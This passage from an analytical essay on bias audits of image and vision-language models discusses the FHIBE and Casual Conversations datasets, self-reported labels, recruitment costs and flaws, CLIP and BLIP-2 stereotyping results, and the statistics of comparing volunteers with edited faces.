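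In all four models, basketball was a more common theme in stories about Black people. In GPT-4 Turbo and Ovis1.6, it also increased more steeply for Black people than for white people as they looked more typical of their race. A model may therefore apply the same stereotype more strongly to one man than to another when both call themselves Black, and an audit that uses only self-reported groups would average over the difference.

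These results rest on few faces. The main analysis gives every pair of pictures its own baseline but doesn't account for the same face appearing in many pairs, so one unusual woman could affect a large share of the comparisons among women. Agreement among the four models doesn't remove this problem, because they all received the same 40 pictures.

### From Casual Conversations to FHIBE

Studio portraits also can't show how a model treats people in ordinary surroundings. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues at Sony AI, 2025) presents FHIBE, which was collected to test this. It has 10,318 pictures of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. Participants could submit pictures they had taken as early as 2011, so not every photograph was new, but everyone had to agree to the use of their pictures for evaluating AI.

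Meta's Casual Conversations is the main earlier set of this type. The first version has 45,186 videos of 3,011 people in five US cities, and the second has 26,467 videos of 5,567 people in seven countries. Participants stated their own age and gender, while annotators judged their skin tone. Most videos show only the head and shoulders of someone facing the camera indoors.

Several videos of the same person can help separate chance features of one recording from lasting ones. In an audit of CLIP and BLIP-2 on the second version, summarized by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, 245 of 5,566 people received harmful labels in every one of their videos. A single bad frame can't explain that, but filming in the same room each time might. Masks, glasses, beards and moustaches considerably reduced the share of harmful labels, so an auditor comparing men and women in these videos would need to account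 for beards.

### What participants report

The supplement to *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* lists the answers participants could choose from. These answers are among the most useful labels for audits.

| Label | Options | Who provides it |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestry | Five world regions, with optional subregions | Participant |
| Pronouns | She, he, they, ze, none of these, prefer not to say | Participant |
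| Hair | Four types from straight to kinky-coily, plus length and style | Participant |
| Light | Six directions | Participant |
| Camera position | At, above or below eye level | Participant |
| Head pose and camera distance | Typical or atypical pose; five distances | Annotators |

FHIBE records ancestry by world region because racial categories differ between countries. Regions are more stable, but they can be a poor guide to appearance. An Egyptian and a Nigerian may both choose "Africa", and people of any race whose families have long lived in the United States may choose "Northern America". When participants name a region but no subregion, the analysis counts them in all its subregions, so an Egyptian who ticks only "Africa" also counts as West African and Southern African.

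FHIBE uses pronouns as a proxy for gender because they are more public than gender identity, which can be sensitive. Participants may still not always state the pronouns they prefer. Hutiri and Hoag (2025), in *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Crowdwork Sheet*, note that people could limit their risk by choosing categories acceptable in their circumstances. For example, a trans woman living somewhere hostile to trans people may reasonably choose "he" for a public dataset.

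FHIBE participants can withdraw their pictures at any time and keep their payment. Sony AI then tries to replace each withdrawn picture with a similar one, matched on pronouns, age group and ancestry, and requires users of the set to delete the original. Participants therefore have far more control over their pictures than people whose photographs are collected from the web. Because the set can change between two audits, auditors should report which version they used.

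### Cost, stolen pictures and missing groups

The FHIBE project paid vendors nearly $308,500 for 28,703 pictures and spent around $450,000 more on quality checks, legal work and a data platform. The total was roughly $74 for each released picture, not counting the salaries of the 25 researchers, engineers and managers who worked on the project at least part-time. The synthetic grids and all their ratings cost little more than $6,000.

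Xiang and colleagues rejected 6,868 pictures for poor quality or for breaking the project's rules, and 5,855 for problems with consent or copyright forms. They removed another 3,848 because the person submitting the picture might not have been the person in it. Vendors paid more for groups that were hard to recruit, such as older people, which gave dishonest workers a reason to submit pictures of people in those groups.

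To estimate how many such cases remained, the team searched online for pictures of 400 randomly chosen people and found 14 of them, or 3.5%. At the same rate, they would have found about 57 of the roughly 1,600 people they didn't check. Some of these people may have posted their own photographs. But if someone else submitted a stolen picture, that person guessed or invented the "self-reported" ancestry and pronouns.

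The checks widened some gaps in coverage, because the suspicious pictures more often showed older people, people with lighter skin and people with ancestry in Europe, the Americas or Oceania. Africa supplied 44.7% of the final pictures and Asia and Oceania 40.6%, while only 4.4% came from Europe and 4.2% from Latin America and the Caribbean. The strong African coverage is a gain for auditors, since Africa accounts for less than 3.1% of the pictures in COCO, FACET and Casual Conversations.

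Participants also had to pass a short English test. FHIBE's African participants are thus people who know some English, and they do paid work online. Residents of California, Illinois, Texas, Washington and mainland China could not take part (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025, *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet*).

Dividing people by pronouns, age, ancestry subregion and skin tone produces 1,234 groups, with a median of nine pictures each. The main participants contributed about six pictures on average, so a typical group may contain only one or two people. The set can support comparisons between broad groups, but few between groups this narrow.

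### Tracing a gap to hair

The detailed labels are most useful for investigating why a model does worse on one group. Xiang and colleagues scored a model on every picture, then trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, to predict the scores from the recorded features. They treated the features that helped most with the prediction as possible explanations, and used a single decision tree to see whether each went with better or worse performance.

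RetinaFace, which locates faces in pictures, was more accurate for people with she/her pronouns than for those with he/him pronouns. A lack of visible hair was one of the features that stood out. Among people with he/him pronouns, it often meant baldness, which made the face harder to detect. It was less common among people with she/her pronouns, and was usually due to close-fitting headwear that left the outline of the face clear.

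Three systems that decide whether two pictures show the same person, ArcFace, CurricularFace and FaceNet, were less accurate for people with she/her pronouns. The researchers traced this to the greater variety of hairstyles in that group. They say less detailed sets had not revealed the role of hairstyle, although *Gendered Differences in Face Recognition Accuracy* had identified it four years earlier. They sensibly suggest making the systems less sensitive to hairstyle instead of collecting ever more pictures of women.

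The method also helped investigate why FHIBE and FACET gave conflicting results. Models that detect people did better on darker skin in FHIBE but on lighter skin in FACET. For one model, Faster R-CNN, accuracy depended on the number of visible body points, such as elbows and knees. Xiang and colleagues found no significant difference by skin tone among pictures with many visible points. Hidden body parts may well explain the gap, but pictures with many visible points are also fewer and easier, so a small difference would be harder to detect.

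All of these explanations are observational. A random forest can find only recorded features, and small unrecorded ones may matter. In *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, Hirota (2025) changed details unrelated to gender, for example by shifting colours or blurring the background, and found that even small changes affected measurements of gender bias.

The labels are also imperfect. In a test with 70 pictures, annotations of features such as hairstyle and scene matched more than 80% of the time within a vendor but only 70% between vendors, below the project's 75% threshold for acceptable agreement. Errors in hair labels would usually make hair look less important than it is, so they are unlikely to have created the link between baldness and missed faces.

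### CLIP and BLIP-2

Xiang and colleagues also tested two vision-language models, but both are several years old, so the results are weak evidence about current chatbots. CLIP, which had to match pictures to descriptions of gender, chose a gender-neutral description for 69% of people with he/him pronouns and 38% of those with she/her pronouns. It made the fewest gender errors on conventional combinations, such as he/him pronouns with short hair, and often misclassified people with he/him pronouns and long hair.

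As with the parliamentary portraits, human viewers might make some of the same mistakes. FHIBE has no perceived gender labels, so it can't show whether CLIP depends on hair more than people do.

CLIP also associated people of African ancestry with outdoor scenes. The researchers tested this by covering the person with a black mask and having CLIP classify the scene again. Accuracy rose for indoor pictures and fell for outdoor ones, most clearly for people of African ancestry. Because the setting stayed the same, this is fairly strong evidence that the person influenced the classification. CLIP's tendency to label pictures of people with African or Asian ancestry as rural is harder to interpret. More of these pictures may have been taken in the countryside, and FHIBE's scene labels don't separate rural from urban places.

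When BLIP-2 answered questions about the people in the pictures, it got pronouns wrong about five times as often for people with she/her pronouns. When asked why a person was likeable, it sometimes answered that she was a woman, and its guesses about occupations included "prostitute", "drug dealer" and "thief". Asking what crimes a person had committed produced toxic answers more often for people with he/him pronouns, darker skin, or African or Asian ancestry.

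The crime question assumes that the person is guilty, and the researchers chose the wordings that BLIP-2 answered most often, so the overall rate of toxic answers has little meaning. The differences between groups are more informative, but they may partly reflect the surroundings in the photographs. Repeating the question with the background blacked out, as the team did for CLIP, would show how much of the differences depends on the person.

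### Does self-report settle the label?

Xiang and colleagues argue that guessing people's race and gender from pictures can entrench stereotypes, hurt those who are misdescribed, and make results less valid. Some questions require self-reported labels. For example, nobody can say that CLIP misgendered a person without knowing that person's pronouns.

A self-report doesn't record how the person looks, though, so it can dilute a gap based on appearance just as a classifier's mistakes do. Suppose viewers would call 85% of people who report African ancestry Black, and 1% of those who report European ancestry. If the model guesses "high income" ten points less often for people who look Black, and responds to nothing else, the gap between the two ancestry groups is

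$$10 \times (0.85 - 0.01) = 8.4 \text{ points}$$

That result correctly describes how people of African ancestry fare in this set, but it understates how differently the model treats people who look Black.

The Chicago photographs allow both analyses. With FHIBE, an auditor would have to collect perceived labels, which would bring back the guesswork its creators avoided. The auditor could at least store the viewers' answers separately and keep the self-reports unchanged.

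Self-reports also have a reliability problem. Hutiri and Hoag state that no reliability tests are possible for labels such as ancestry and pronouns, and that checks could catch only systematic errors. No outsider can correct these labels, but a team could ask the same participants again a month later. This would reveal careless answers and some dishonest ones, though a changed answer might also be sincere.

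### Fifty strangers and fifty edited faces

Even perfect labels don't make two volunteers alike. Say a model's friendliness scores have a standard deviation of ten points among people of the same race, and the true gap between Black and white people is two points. With 50 volunteers from each group, the standard error of the measured gap is

$$\sqrt{\frac{10^2}{50} + \frac{10^2}{50}} = 2 \text{ points}$$

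so the auditor could easily miss the gap or find one in the wrong direction. If the auditor instead edited 50 faces to show each person as both races, and the difference between the two versions had a standard deviation of four points, the standard error would be $4/\sqrt{50}$, or about 0.57 points. Photographs of different people would need 625 volunteers per group to match that, which is more than the whole Chicago database contains.

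More volunteers would reduce the random error but not differences in who volunteers. The Chicago team recruited through a university laboratory in the city centre, sought out amateur actors, and had participants bring in people they knew. If a larger share of the white volunteers were actors, for instance, they might look more confident than the other groups even with a neutral face. FHIBE could have the same problem on a larger scale, because online work attracts different people in Lagos and London. If the Nigerian participants were unusually well educated, their clothes and homes might affect a model's output, and the audit would understate any bias against other Nigerians.
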